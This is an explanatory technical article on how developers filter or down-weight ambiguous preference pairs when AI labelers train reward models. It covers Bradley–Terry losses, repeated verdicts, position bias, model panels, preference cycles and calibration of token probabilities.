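# Filtering ambiguous preference pairs by AI labeler disagreement and confidence

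## How AI preference labels train a reward model

Filtering ambiguous preference pairs is a way of cleaning the data developers use to train AI assistants. In much of this training, a developer gives the assistant a prompt, collects two responses, and asks a judge which is better. The developer uses thousands of these verdicts to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any response a score. The assistant then learns by trial and error to write responses that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) because the first judges were people. In a newer variant, the judge is a language model, called an AI labeler, that applies a written principle such as "choose the less harmful response".

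An AI labeler will usually pick a response even when neither is clearly better. For some pairs, its choice changes when a developer repeats the question or swaps the order of the responses. For others, it assigns nearly equal probabilities to the two responses, such as 52 and 48 percent. Filtering in the narrow sense means removing these pairs before training the reward model. Developers can also keep them and handle them more cautiously. The better option depends on why the labeler was uncertain and how training would have used its verdict.

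### From a principle to a training target

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic introduced labeling against written principles in *Constitutional AI*. They had their assistant write two responses to each of a set of prompts meant to provoke harmful behaviour. They then gave the labeler a multiple-choice question containing the conversation, one principle, and the two responses as options A and B. One principle was to choose the less harmful response, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give.

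In the basic version, the labeler chooses between two responses without writing out its reasoning. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so Bai and colleagues took the probabilities of the options A and B and rescaled them to sum to one. If the labeler puts 0.60 on A, 0.20 on B and the rest on other words, the label probability p for response A is 0.60 / 0.80, or 0.75. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles, drew one at random for each comparison, and produced 182,831 labeled pairs, one per prompt.

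The label probability determines the reward model's training target. A soft label uses the probability itself, so a probability of 0.75 for response A gives a target of 0.75. A hard label records only which response is preferred, as 1 if the probability is above 0.5 and 0 if it is below. Pairs with probabilities of 0.97 and 0.52 therefore get the same hard label. People who click on the better response also produce hard labels, as does an AI labeler when the developer stores only its final answer.

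### From targets to scores

A reward model is usually a language model with its final layer replaced. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the common design, in which a small linear layer converts the model's internal representation at the end of the text into a single number that scores the response to the prompt.

Nothing in the labels fixes what that number should be, since they record only which response won. The link between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden positive strength, and that the probability of one item beating another is its own strength divided by the sum of both. If each strength is written as e raised to a score r, the formula reduces to

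P(response 1 wins) = σ(r₁ − r₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

where σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Only the reward gap r₁ − r₂ matters. A gap of 0 gives each response a 50 percent chance, a gap of 1 gives the first response 73 percent, and a gap of 3 gives it 95 percent. Adding ten points to both scores changes nothing.

The model is a simplification, and its users know it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, recommends reading it as a local approximation: real labels also carry fatigue, differences in expertise and disagreement about values, and the appeal of Bradley–Terry is that it yields a simple loss. A loss is the quantity that training tries to make small. For a reward gap d and a target t it is the cross-entropy

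loss = −t · log σ(d) − (1 − t) · log(1 − σ(d))

and its slope with respect to the gap is σ(d) − t, the predicted probability minus the target. Training therefore widens the gap while the prediction sits below the target, narrows it while the prediction sits above, and comes to rest where the two meet. For a target of 0.75 that happens at a gap of about 1.1. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the same reading of the loss: the reward model adjusts its win probabilities until they match the win rates in the data.

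### What a hard label does to a tie

With a hard label of 1, the loss has no minimum at any finite reward gap d. Its slope is σ(d) − 1, which is always negative, so widening the gap always lowers the loss further. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024) states that only an infinite reward gap attains a target probability of 1.

Rewarding a wider gap does limited damage when a pair has an obvious winner, because the gap should be wide anyway. If two responses are equally good, however, the correct gap is 0, where the loss is 0.69. Widening the gap to 1 lowers the loss to 0.31, and widening it to 3 lowers it to 0.05, though nothing about the responses justifies either change. The slope of the loss also has a size of 0.5 at a gap of 0, but only about 0.05 at a gap of 3, where a well-learned clear pair might be. As long as the reward model scores the tie correctly,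 the tie therefore pushes the gap wider about ten times as strongly as a pair the model has already learned.

If the dataset contained the same tie a hundred times and the labeler chose effectively at random each time, about half the labels would be 1 and half 0, and the training updates would cancel out near a reward gap of zero. Preference datasets rarely repeat pairs like this. With one verdict per pair, a large network can memorise the random label or attach the reward to some surface feature that the winner happened to have. Updates from different ties also fail to cancel if the labeler breaks ties by habit, such as favouring the longer response, because they then all push the reward in the same direction. Developers limit memorisation by going through the data only once, which Lambert calls the most common practice. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon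 and colleagues, 2019) did this with human labels. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) still lists predicted probabilities that converge to 1 as a common failure of Bradley–Terry reward models.

Experiments with human labels show the effect in trained models. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Bradley–Terry reward models on two datasets in which several people had judged each pair, then tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. On MultiPref, one of the two datasets, the model trained on majority labels gave its favoured response an average win probability of 0.79 where annotators agreed on a winner and 0.66 where most called the pair a tie. Training on every individual label lowered the average to 0.58 for ties, but also to 0.67 for agreed winners. A much larger public reward model, with 27 billion parameters,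 gave 0.76 on the ties. These averages somewhat overstate the problem because they always use the response that the reward model scored higher, so they cannot fall below 0.5 and any random error in the scores raises them, but 0.76 is still a clear preference for pairs that most annotators called ties.

Many of the experiments on uncertain pairs use direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023). DPO trains the assistant on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It defines a response's reward as a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the assistant now gives the response to the probability that a frozen earlier copy gives it. It then puts the difference between two such rewards through the same sigmoid and loss. A hard label on a tie therefore keeps pushing the two rewards apart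 without limit, as it does in a reward model, but in DPO this changes the assistant's own behaviour, so an improvement or decline under DPO is only indirect evidence about reward models.

### Why a verdict comes out uncertain

The two responses in a pair usually come from one assistant answering one prompt, so many pairs differ by little more than wording. Ziegler and colleagues noticed early that their comparisons had no unambiguous right answer, especially when the outputs were similar. When the researchers themselves picked the best of four texts, they agreed with each other only about 60 percent of the time, against 25 percent for guessing, even though they had a shared understanding of the task and were trying to be consistent.

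A vague principle, or one that conflicts with another, has the same effect. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that every preference label requires some interpretation, because an instruction like "avoid harm" does not specify how to trade harm against other aims in a borderline case. To measure how often principles conflict, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, had GPT-4o judge which response in a pair better followed each of 21 principles, one principle at a time. At least two principles favored different responses in 15 to 20 percent of the pairs across two public safety datasets. In one of their illustrations, "Take an aspirin" is the more helpful response, but "See a doctor" better follows the principle of referring people to experts. In the remaining pairs, the principles either agreed or had no bearing on the choice.

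The count depends on how GPT-4o interpreted the principles, and Buyl and colleagues concede that many are too vague to apply without discretion. They also doubt that better drafting would solve the problem. Making principles more specific reduces conflicts but leaves more pairs undecided, while adding principles decides more pairs but creates new conflicts. When one principle is drawn at random for each question, as in Constitutional AI, a conflict between two principles shows up only if a second draw for the same pair reverses the verdict.

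Sometimes one response is also better but the labeler cannot tell. The worse response may contain an error in the seventh line of a proof, or misstate a drug interaction that the labeler's training barely covered. The uncertainty then depends on the labeler as well as the pair, and another labeler might have none. Buyl and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. On pairs from one dataset where the principles agreed on a winner, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose against them 9 percent of the time, DeepSeek-V3 16 percent and the much smaller Llama-3 8B 66 percent. Some of that spread may reflect different readings of what "better" means, and GPT-4o had defined the agreed winner. The models could also decline to choose, and those pairs were excluded from the percentages, so the three figures may come from different sets of pairs.

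Research on human annotators classifies disagreement in similar ways. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces it to the data, the task or the annotator, and adds that these sources interact. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates noise from disagreement that is inherent in the question. Noise comes from mistakes and unclear guidelines, and better instructions can often fix it.

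The most important distinction for filtering is between ambiguous pairs and hard pairs. A pair is ambiguous if the principle and the responses do not settle which response is better. A pair is hard if one response is better but a given labeler or model struggles to recognise it. Removing a pair whose responses are nearly equal in quality takes almost nothing useful out of the reward model's training data, but removing a hard pair may take out a distinction the model has not yet learned. If the ambiguity comes from a badly drafted principle, it is better to redraft the principle than to delete the pairs. A filter based only on label probability cannot separate these cases, because each of them can produce the same value, such as 0.52.

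### Four example pairs

The four pairs below are invented for illustration. The last two columns give the labeler's probability that response 1 is better, first with response 1 at the top of the question and then with response 2 at the top.

| Pair | Prompt and principle | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 1 on top | Response 2 on top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pair | "How can I secretly track my ex's phone?" Principle: choose the less harmful response. | Declines, and explains that covert tracking is abusive and often illegal | Explains how to install a hidden tracking app | 0.97 | 0.95 |
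| Near tie | "What is the capital of Australia?" Principle: choose the more accurate response. | "The capital of Australia is Canberra." | "Canberra is Australia's capital." | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Order-driven pair | "Should I tell my friend that her husband is cheating?" Principle: choose the kinder response. | Advises telling her soon and in private | Advises giving the husband a week to tell her himself | 0.92 | 0.10 |
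| Leaning pair | "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood-pressure tablets?" Principle: choose the less harmful response. | Warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, and suggests asking a pharmacist | Calls an occasional dose fine for everybody | 0.72 | 0.64 |

Confidence measures how far p is from an even split, calculated as |2p − 1| so that it runs from 0 to 1. Averaged over both orders, the clear pair has a p of 0.96 and a confidence of 0.92, and the leaning pair has a p of 0.68 and a confidence of 0.36. The near tie and the order-driven pair both average 0.51, with a confidence of 0.02, but for different reasons. The labeler had almost no preference in the near tie, while in the order-driven pair it strongly preferred whichever response was listed first. A developer who asked only once, with response 1 listed first, would have recorded a confidence of 0.84 for the order-driven pair and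 trusted it almost as much as the clear one. The leaning pair is a hard pair because a pharmacist would choose response 1 without much hesitation, but the labeler favors it only weakly.

A developer can handle ambiguous pairs in four ways. The developer can drop pairs below a chosen confidence threshold, or down-weight them by multiplying their loss by a number less than one, so that they affect the scores less. A third option is to train on soft labels, which keeps each pair at full weight but replaces the target of 1 with the labeler's probability. For the leaning pair, training then moves the reward gap toward about 0.75, whereas a target of 1 would keep widening it without limit. Finally, the developer can have the pair judged again by asking the same labeler further questions or by using a stronger labeler or a person.

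## Disagreement between repeated verdicts as a sign of ambiguity

Developers cannot always see a labeler's probabilities. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 labelers from nine providers and reports that most of the providers do not release these probabilities. A developer can still learn how settled a verdict is by requesting it several times and computing the vote share, the fraction of verdicts that favor the first response. If four out of five verdicts favor response 1, the vote share is 0.8. A vote share near 0 or 1 means the verdicts mostly agree, and one near 0.5 means they are split.

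The meaning of a split depends on what, if anything, the developer changed between verdicts. A developer can repeat the same question, reverse the order of the responses, change the principle, or ask several models. Most of the evidence comes from studies of how labelers grade AI systems. The researchers compared verdicts but did not train a reward model on them.

### Repeating the same question

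The temperature setting controls how randomly a language model chooses words. At 1, the model draws each word according to the probabilities it assigns, and at 0 it always takes the most probable word. If a labeler answers with a single letter at temperature 1, each repeated verdict is a draw from the label probability p, so the vote share is a noisy estimate of p. If the labeler writes out its reasoning first, each run can follow a different argument, and the vote share reflects how often those arguments lead to each response.

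Even at temperature 0, small numerical differences in how providers run their models change some verdicts. Without these differences, a labeler that leans 52 to 48 would give the same answer every time, and repetition would reveal nothing. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 50 pairs ten times each at temperature 0, with identical inputs. All ten verdicts matched on 40 pairs. On the other ten pairs, two runs disagreed about a third of the time.

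Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, collected 50 verdicts on each of 29 pairs from two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. At temperature 1, an average of 13.6 percent of verdicts went against the majority for their pair. Most of this disagreement came from a minority of pairs. The median was 4 percent for one labeler and 6 percent for the other, but each labeler exceeded 20 percent on eight of the 29 pairs. At temperature 0, the averages fell to 2.8 and 7.9 percent. Yagubyan chose responses of similar quality and shuffled their order between trials, so the figures are probably higher than for ordinary pairs and partly reflect the order of the responses. The rate also depends on the labeler and the task. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that its most self-consistent labeler gave the same judgment in all three runs only 61.3 percent of the time on MT-Bench, a set of conversations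 for comparing assistants.

Some of these unstable pairs look like near ties. When Yagubyan's labelers scored each response separately on a ten-point scale, the two responses in a pair differed by an average of only 0.19 points for one labeler and 0.36 for the other. But coding and reasoning were among the least stable categories, where one response may contain a mistake that the labeler detects on some runs and misses on others. A split between repeated verdicts therefore shows that this labeler is uncertain, but not whether the pair is ambiguous or hard.

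### What a small number of votes can separate

A few votes give only a rough measure of even the labeler's own uncertainty. Let s be the true vote share, the share a response would get if the developer repeated the comparison endlessly. If the verdicts are independent, the chance that n of them all agree is sⁿ + (1 − s)ⁿ. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each of four filters would keep. In the last two columns, the required majority can favor either response.

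| True vote share | Both of 2 agree | All 5 agree | At least 4 of 5 agree | At least 15 of 20 agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 82% | 59% | 92% | 99% |
| 0.8 | 68% | 33% | 74% | 80% |
| 0.7 | 58% | 17% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.6 | 52% | 9% | 42% | 13% |
| 0.5 (exact tie) | 50% | 6% | 38% | 4% |

Agreement between two verdicts is a weak filter for ambiguity. Suppose a dataset has 700 pairs with a true vote share of 0.9 and 300 exact ties. Requiring two verdicts to agree keeps 574 of the clearer pairs and 150 of the ties, so the proportion of ties falls only from 30 to 21 percent. Requiring five verdicts to agree lowers it to 4 percent but discards 287 of the clearer pairs. Requiring at least 15 of 20 verdicts to agree keeps about 692 of the clearer pairs and 12 ties. The extra votes mainly preserve clearer pairs that a strict rule on few votes would discard.

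Telling a slight preference from a tie takes too many votes to be affordable. For a vote share s from n votes, the standard error, or typical sampling error, is √(s(1 − s)/n). Near an even split, it is about 0.22 for five votes and 0.11 for 20. It takes about 100 votes to reach 0.05, which puts a share of 0.6 two standard errors from an even split. Requiring five votes to be unanimous also lets through some wrong labels. When the labeler prefers one response 60 percent of the time, few pairs pass this filter, and in about 12 percent of those that do, all five votes favor the response the labeler usually rejects.

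Yagubyan found a similar pattern by drawing smaller samples from the 50 verdicts on each pair. The majority verdict in samples of 11 matched the majority of all 50 in 95 percent of draws, averaged over all pairs. For the 15 pairs on which at least a tenth of the verdicts went against the majority, samples of 15 were needed to match it 90 percent of the time. Five verdicts can therefore separate strong preferences from near ties across a large dataset, but they are too few to judge any single pair reliably.

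### Reversing the order of the responses

Repeating a comparison does not reveal a bias that affects every verdict the same way. Norman and colleagues ran all their tests at temperature 0. On MT-Bench, the small model Qwen 3 8B had a reliability of 0.992 across repeated runs, where 1 is perfect, but the share of its verdicts favoring the response listed first was 19 percentage points away from an even split. Swapping the order of the responses exposes this bias because a labeler that chooses by position will pick a different response when the order changes.

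A reversal after the swap shows that position influenced the verdict, but one response may still be better. Norman and colleagues compared 16 labelers on MT-Bench, where the reference labels are human preferences, and on JudgeBench. The median labeler changed its verdict after a swap on 9 percent of MT-Bench pairs and 17 percent of JudgeBench pairs. Each JudgeBench pair has one objectively correct response, so most of the reversals there presumably mark hard pairs rather than ambiguous ones. The reversal rate also depends on the labeler. Llama 3.3 70B changed its verdict on 8 percent of MT-Bench pairs and 25 percent of JudgeBench pairs, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. A developer who discarded every pair on which Llama reversed would lose many that a stronger labeler could have settled.

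Swap consistency has been used to filter reward-model training data since at least 2024. Quan (2024), in *DMoERM*, trained a reward model for mostly Chinese conversations and used the commercial model ERNIE Bot to label response pairs on single capabilities, such as empathy in role-play. ERNIE Bot judged each pair twice, with the order swapped the second time, and Quan kept only the pairs on which it chose the same response both times. On role-play, the reward model's agreement with human preferences rose from 56 percent after the first stage of training to 68 percent after the last. Quan also trained a separate specialist for each capability and combined their outputs, so the filter's contribution to this gain is unknown.

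Quan argued that the filter also removes pairs whose responses barely differ. It removes more of these ties when the labeler has a stronger position bias. If a labeler picks the first-listed response in a tie with probability q, it picks the same response in both orders with probability 2q(1 − q). For an unbiased labeler that is 50 percent, so half the ties pass the filter, as in the table above. For a labeler that favors the first position 90 percent of the time, only 18 percent pass. The filter does not catch biases unrelated to position. For example, a labeler that breaks ties by length will choose the longer response in both orders.

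The four invented pairs from the previous section show the drawback of such a filter. If the labeler samples one verdict in each order from the probabilities given there, the filter keeps the clear pair 92 percent of the time, the leaning pair, on drug safety, 56 percent, the near tie 50 percent, and the order-driven pair 16 percent. It usually removes the order-driven pair, but it hardly distinguishes the near tie, which offers no useful training signal, from the leaning pair, which has a correct answer that the labeler only weakly favors. Where probabilities are available, a developer can average them over both orders instead of discarding the pair.

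### Rewording or exchanging the principle

Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning should not change the winner. When Yagubyan gave the two labelers a second version of the instructions on ten of the pairs, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. The second version also asked for step-by-step evaluation, so the two versions differed in more than phrasing. A pair whose winner depends on the phrasing is still a bad candidate for a hard label. The disagreement cannot show which phrasing is closer to what the developer meant, and if the same rewording changes the winner in many pairs, the problem is probably in the instructions.

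Having the labeler judge the same pair of responses under different principles reveals conflicts between those principles. Repeating the judgment under a single principle misses these conflicts if the labeler is sure of its answer under each. Buyl and colleagues found that some pairs of principles conflict far more often than others. A filter that removes examples on which principles disagree would therefore mostly delete conflicts between a few particular principles, and those are the examples that could teach a reward model which principle should prevail.

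Counting votes across principles also requires letting the labeler abstain. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026), a labeler votes for response A, response B or "not applicable" under each principle. A principle's coverage is the fraction of pairs on which it gets a vote for A or B, and its accuracy is the fraction of those votes that match the known preference. If the labeler couldn't abstain, it would have to vote on two poems even under a principle about medical advice, which would pull the vote share towards one half or towards some habit of the labeler. But abstentions may leave very few votes to count. If only 3 of 20 principles apply and they split two to one, the vote share is 0.67, but the sampling error is larger than with five votes.

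*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* treats these votes as a way to explain existing preference data. Filtering training pairs by their vote share over several principles would be a small extension, but a published test of a reward model trained on the remaining pairs is hard to find.

### Asking several models

A panel of different models can reveal the quirks of any one of them. Yagubyan's two labelers contradicted themselves at almost the same rate, yet their majority verdicts agreed on only 22 of the 29 pairs. Disagreement within a panel may mean that the pair is ambiguous, but it may also mean that one model is weaker than the rest or has a different threshold for calling a tie.

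Models can agree on a wrong verdict because they can share the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The models agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1 percent of these, compared with about 0.02 percent if their errors had been independent. Unanimity was still informative, since the panel's majority was right on only 63 percent of the remaining items.

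The arithmetic for repeated verdicts breaks down here because it assumes independence. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of labelers and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With ρ at 0, nine labelers count as nine votes, and with ρ at 1 they count as one. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.39, which makes nine labelers worth about 2.2 votes. On 1,000 preference pairs from RewardBench, a test set for reward models, the correlation was 0.44 and the panel was worth 2.0 votes. Rewording the question and raising the temperature to 0.5 left the original result almost unchanged, while asking the models to reason first lowered it to 1.9.

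Stronger models also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench pairs. Each was right on 91 to 93 percent of them, but all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as chance would predict, so the panel provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent votes. Adding five small open-weight models to a panel of six frontier models doubled the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8, because the small models made different mistakes. Despite having more effective votes, the mixed panel was less accurate than the three frontier models from different providers, with a majority verdict that was right 91.5 percent of the time, against 93.3 percent for theirs.

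Shared errors matter for filtering because they can produce confident but wrong labels. Suppose the longer response in a pair contains a subtle error, and every labeler tends to favor length. The true vote share for the wrong response might be 0.95. Five verdicts would then all favor it 77 percent of the time, and collecting a hundred would only make a developer more confident in the wrong winner. More votes from the same labelers improve the estimate of what those labelers tend to choose, but don't correct a bias they all share.

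The effect on training is less well measured. Hossain and colleagues applied a filter that required at least 75 percent of ten open-weight labelers to agree, and it kept 969 of 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They also tried rankings that gave less credit to agreement between labelers with similar errors, but none consistently beat simply counting the labelers that agreed. In a separate experiment, they used DPO to train small models (0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters) on data containing deliberately corrupted pairs that had survived the consensus filter. When at least 20 percent of the data was corrupted, the models separated better from worse responses by a smaller margin on new pairs, but any change in their ranking accuracy was within the margin of error.

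*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate procedure to build a benchmark for reward models that judge trajectories, which are full records of an AI agent's work on a task, including tool use. Three labelers score each trajectory from 1 to 5, and the median becomes its score. A further review follows if the scores differ by two points or more, if the labelers disagree about a critical fault such as a safety violation, or if candidates tie. Wang and colleagues discard whatever is still ambiguous after this review. They then pair a stronger trajectory with a weaker one, have a labeler compare the two directly, and keep the pair only if the comparison confirms the order.

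Wang and colleagues filter pairs by labeler disagreement but deliberately keep those whose median scores differ by a single point, so that the benchmark stays difficult. Two people independently judged 291 of the finished pairs, and their agreement ranged from 0.71 to 0.86 across four kinds of task, as measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). That suggests few of the remaining pairs are truly ambiguous. The audit did not cover the discarded pairs, so we don't know how many of those also had a clear winner. Losing good pairs matters little for a test set like this one, but a reward model in training might have learned from them.

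### Contradictions across pairs

Verdicts can also contradict each other across pairs even if each one is stable. A labeler may prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this preference cycle, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on the three verdicts with equal weight minimizes its training loss by giving all three responses the same score.

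Liu, Zhang and colleagues (*Taming the Judge*, 2025) measured how often a labeler's verdicts form a cycle. They used prompts from RewardBench 2 that each had one good response and three worse ones, had each labeler compare all six pairs, and counted the prompts with at least one cycle. The rate averaged 4.9 percent across labelers, with a high of 6.7 percent. It rises with the number of responses per prompt, since more responses can form more cycles. It cannot be measured on datasets with a single pair per prompt, such as the one Bai and colleagues built for Constitutional AI.

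A labeler with a low cycle rate can still be inaccurate. Liu and colleagues tried four versions of the instructions with one labeler, Qwen3-32B, and the version with the fewest cycles (2.3 percent) was the least accurate (76.8 percent), while the version with the most cycles (6.7 percent) was the most accurate (85.7 percent). One possible reason is that their method ignores ties when looking for cycles, so a labeler that calls more ties has fewer chances to produce a cycle. Checking for cycles also misses most ambiguity. If three responses are equally good and the labeler picks every winner at random, only two of the eight possible outcomes form a cycle, so three quarters of such triples look consistent.

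Liu and colleagues repair the contradictions by drawing an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison and removing the smallest set of arrows that leaves no cycle. They then score each response by its remaining wins minus its remaining losses. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat D. Before the repair, A, B and C each have two wins and one loss, for a score of 1, and D has −3. Removing the verdict that C beats A gives A a score of 2, B 1 and C 0. But removing either of the other two verdicts in the cycle would be an equally small change and would put a different response on top. If the three responses are really equal, the scores were more accurate before the repair. The repair is better justified when several cycles share one arrow, because that single verdict is then the most likely mistake.

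Liu and colleagues used these scores for reinforcement learning without training a separate reward model. Training on the repaired scores raised Qwen3-14B from 49.0 to 52.7 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, while training on plain win rates raised it to 51.4. With the smaller Qwen3-8B, the repaired scores beat win rates by 0.5 points but did slightly worse on a writing benchmark. The researchers also compared ways of handling cycles with the larger model. Removing the smallest set of arrows gave 52.7, compared with 51.6 for breaking cycles at random, 51.2 for leaving them in, and 51.0 for reversing arrows instead of removing them.

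Each of these figures is the best score reached at any point in two training runs, so differences of about a point are hard to distinguish from chance. If the ordering holds, it favors deleting a suspect verdict over reversing it, because deleting a correct verdict only loses a true label, while reversing it also adds a false one.

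## Token probabilities as a measure of the labeler's confidence

Counting repeated verdicts is a slow way to estimate the label probability p. If the provider releases the labeler's token probabilities, a developer can read p directly with one call for each order of the responses. A token is the unit of text a language model writes at each step, usually a word or part of one. This method avoids sampling error, but a labeler can still put 99 percent on the wrong response. A developer has to compare p with labels from people to learn how far to trust it.

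### From two tokens to one probability

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, set out the procedure step by step. Their labeler was PaLM 2, a family of Google models from 2023, and one of their tasks was choosing the better summary of a Reddit post. The prompt explains what makes a good summary, gives the post and two summaries numbered 1 and 2, and ends with "Preferred Summary=", so the next token should be "1" or "2". Lee and colleagues took the log-probabilities of those two tokens, l₁ and l₂, and normalised them with a softmax, which turns any set of scores into probabilities that sum to one:

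p = exp(l₁) / (exp(l₁) + exp(l₂)) = σ(l₁ − l₂)

With two options, the softmax reduces to the sigmoid used in the Bradley–Terry model. For the earlier split of 0.60 and 0.20, the log-probabilities are −0.51 and −1.61. The sigmoid of their difference, 1.10, is the same p of 0.75, and 1.10 is also the reward gap that minimizes the training loss on this soft label.

The softmax over "1" and "2" ignores the probability that the labeler gave to other tokens. A labeler that puts 0.03 on "1", 0.01 on "2" and most of the rest on "Both" still gets a p of 0.75, even though its most likely answer is a tie. Recording the combined probability of "1" and "2" helps catch these cases, and a low total is a reason to check the prompt.

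The developer then repeats the question with the responses in reverse order. The original first response is now number 2, so the second reading is the probability of "2". The final label probability is the average of the two readings.

Lee and colleagues also measured how often PaLM 2 chose the same position in both orders. The large version did so on 18 percent of the summary pairs, the small version on 21 percent and the extra-small version on 56 percent. In these cases, the large version chose the first position 94 percent of the time, while the small and extra-small versions chose the second 91 and 99 percent of the time. A developer correcting for position therefore can't assume that every labeler favors the first response.

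The averaged probabilities then served as soft labels for a reward model, with no pairs dropped. People preferred the resulting assistant's summaries to those of a supervised baseline 71 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for an assistant trained on human labels. Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost about $0.06, including labeling the pair in both orders, and a human label $0.67. Their experiment supports this way of making labels, but it doesn't test whether removing the uncertain ones would have helped.

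*IPO* (Garg, Singh and colleagues, 2025) avoids the effect of response order by showing the labeler one response at a time. It asks whether the response is suitable, normalises the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", and prefers the response with the higher "Yes" probability. In one example, a correct Fibonacci function gets 0.67 and a faulty one 0.35. On RewardBench, eight small models picked the better response 60 to 78 percent of the time with this method. However, two "Yes" probabilities don't directly give the probability that one response is better than the other, so they need to be converted before they can serve as soft labels.

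### What the average hides

For the four invented pairs, the difference between the two readings adds what the average and the confidence leave out:

| Pair | Average p | Confidence | Difference between the two readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pair | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| Near tie | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Order-driven pair | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| Leaning pair | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.08 |

A filter that stores only the average can't distinguish the near tie from the order-driven pair, whose two readings contradict each other. Storing both readings preserves this distinction and requires no extra computation. The near tie is probably safe to drop, but the order-driven pair may have a winner that another labeler could identify.

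More elaborate scores built on the average have the same limitation. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) converts the averaged probability into entropy, a measure of uncertainty that peaks at an even split. Ranking pairs by entropy gives exactly the reverse of ranking them by |2p − 1|. Badshah and colleagues acknowledge that their score penalises position bias through the average without measuring it directly.

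Averaging the probabilities from both orders is still better than only checking whether the verdict reverses, because the average uses the strength of each preference. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared two ways of combining results from the two orders, using the small model Llama 3.1 8B. Picking a winner in each order and then combining the verdicts gave 56.7 percent accuracy on RewardBench, with half credit for ties. Averaging the probabilities before picking a winner gave 73.1 percent. When the two orders disagreed, the stronger preference was often the right one.

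Averaging probabilities can also understate a real preference if the labeler has a strong position bias. Suppose the content of the responses contributes 2 to the difference l₁ − l₂, and being listed first adds 3. The two readings are σ(5) = 0.99 and σ(−1) = 0.27, which average 0.63. Averaging the log-probability differences instead cancels the effect of position and gives σ(2) = 0.88. This works only if position adds about the same amount for every pair, which a developer can check from the stored readings. For the order-driven pair, this method gives 0.53, so that pair remains undecided under both methods.

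### Checking whether the probabilities are right

A labeler is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Among the pairs where it gives its preferred response a probability of about 0.8, that response should be the better one about 80 percent of the time. To check this, a developer needs a sample of pairs with trusted labels, ideally from people applying the same principle. The developer sorts the pairs into bins by the probability of the preferred response, then compares the average probability in each bin with the share of correct verdicts. Here is an invented example with 1,000 pairs:

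| Probability of the preferred response | Pairs | Average probability | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 100 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 100 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 200 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 500 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.15 |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between probability and accuracy, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin. Here it is 0.127. The labeler is overconfident, with an average probability of 85 percent and an accuracy of 72.5 percent. Small samples exaggerate the error, because with 50 pairs in a bin, even a perfectly calibrated labeler would typically show a gap of about 0.05 by chance.

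Calibration matters most when the probabilities are used as soft labels, because the reward model then learns their values. A filter that drops the least confident fifth of the pairs depends only on how the pairs rank by confidence. A labeler that gave 0.75 to every preferred response and was right 75 percent of the time would be perfectly calibrated but useless for filtering, because every pair would have the same confidence. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the chance that a random correct verdict has a higher confidence than a random wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that confidence separates correct verdicts from wrong ones no better than chance.

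Calibration error and AUROC can rank confidence signals differently, so a developer who chooses by calibration error alone may pick a signal that can't tell right verdicts from wrong ones. Badshah and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on human preferences from MT-Bench, using either the token probability from a single order or a confidence that the model stated in words. The token probability had the larger calibration error, at 0.239 against 0.146. But its AUROC was 0.658, while the stated confidence scored 0.497, no better than chance. The results on two other test sets were similar.

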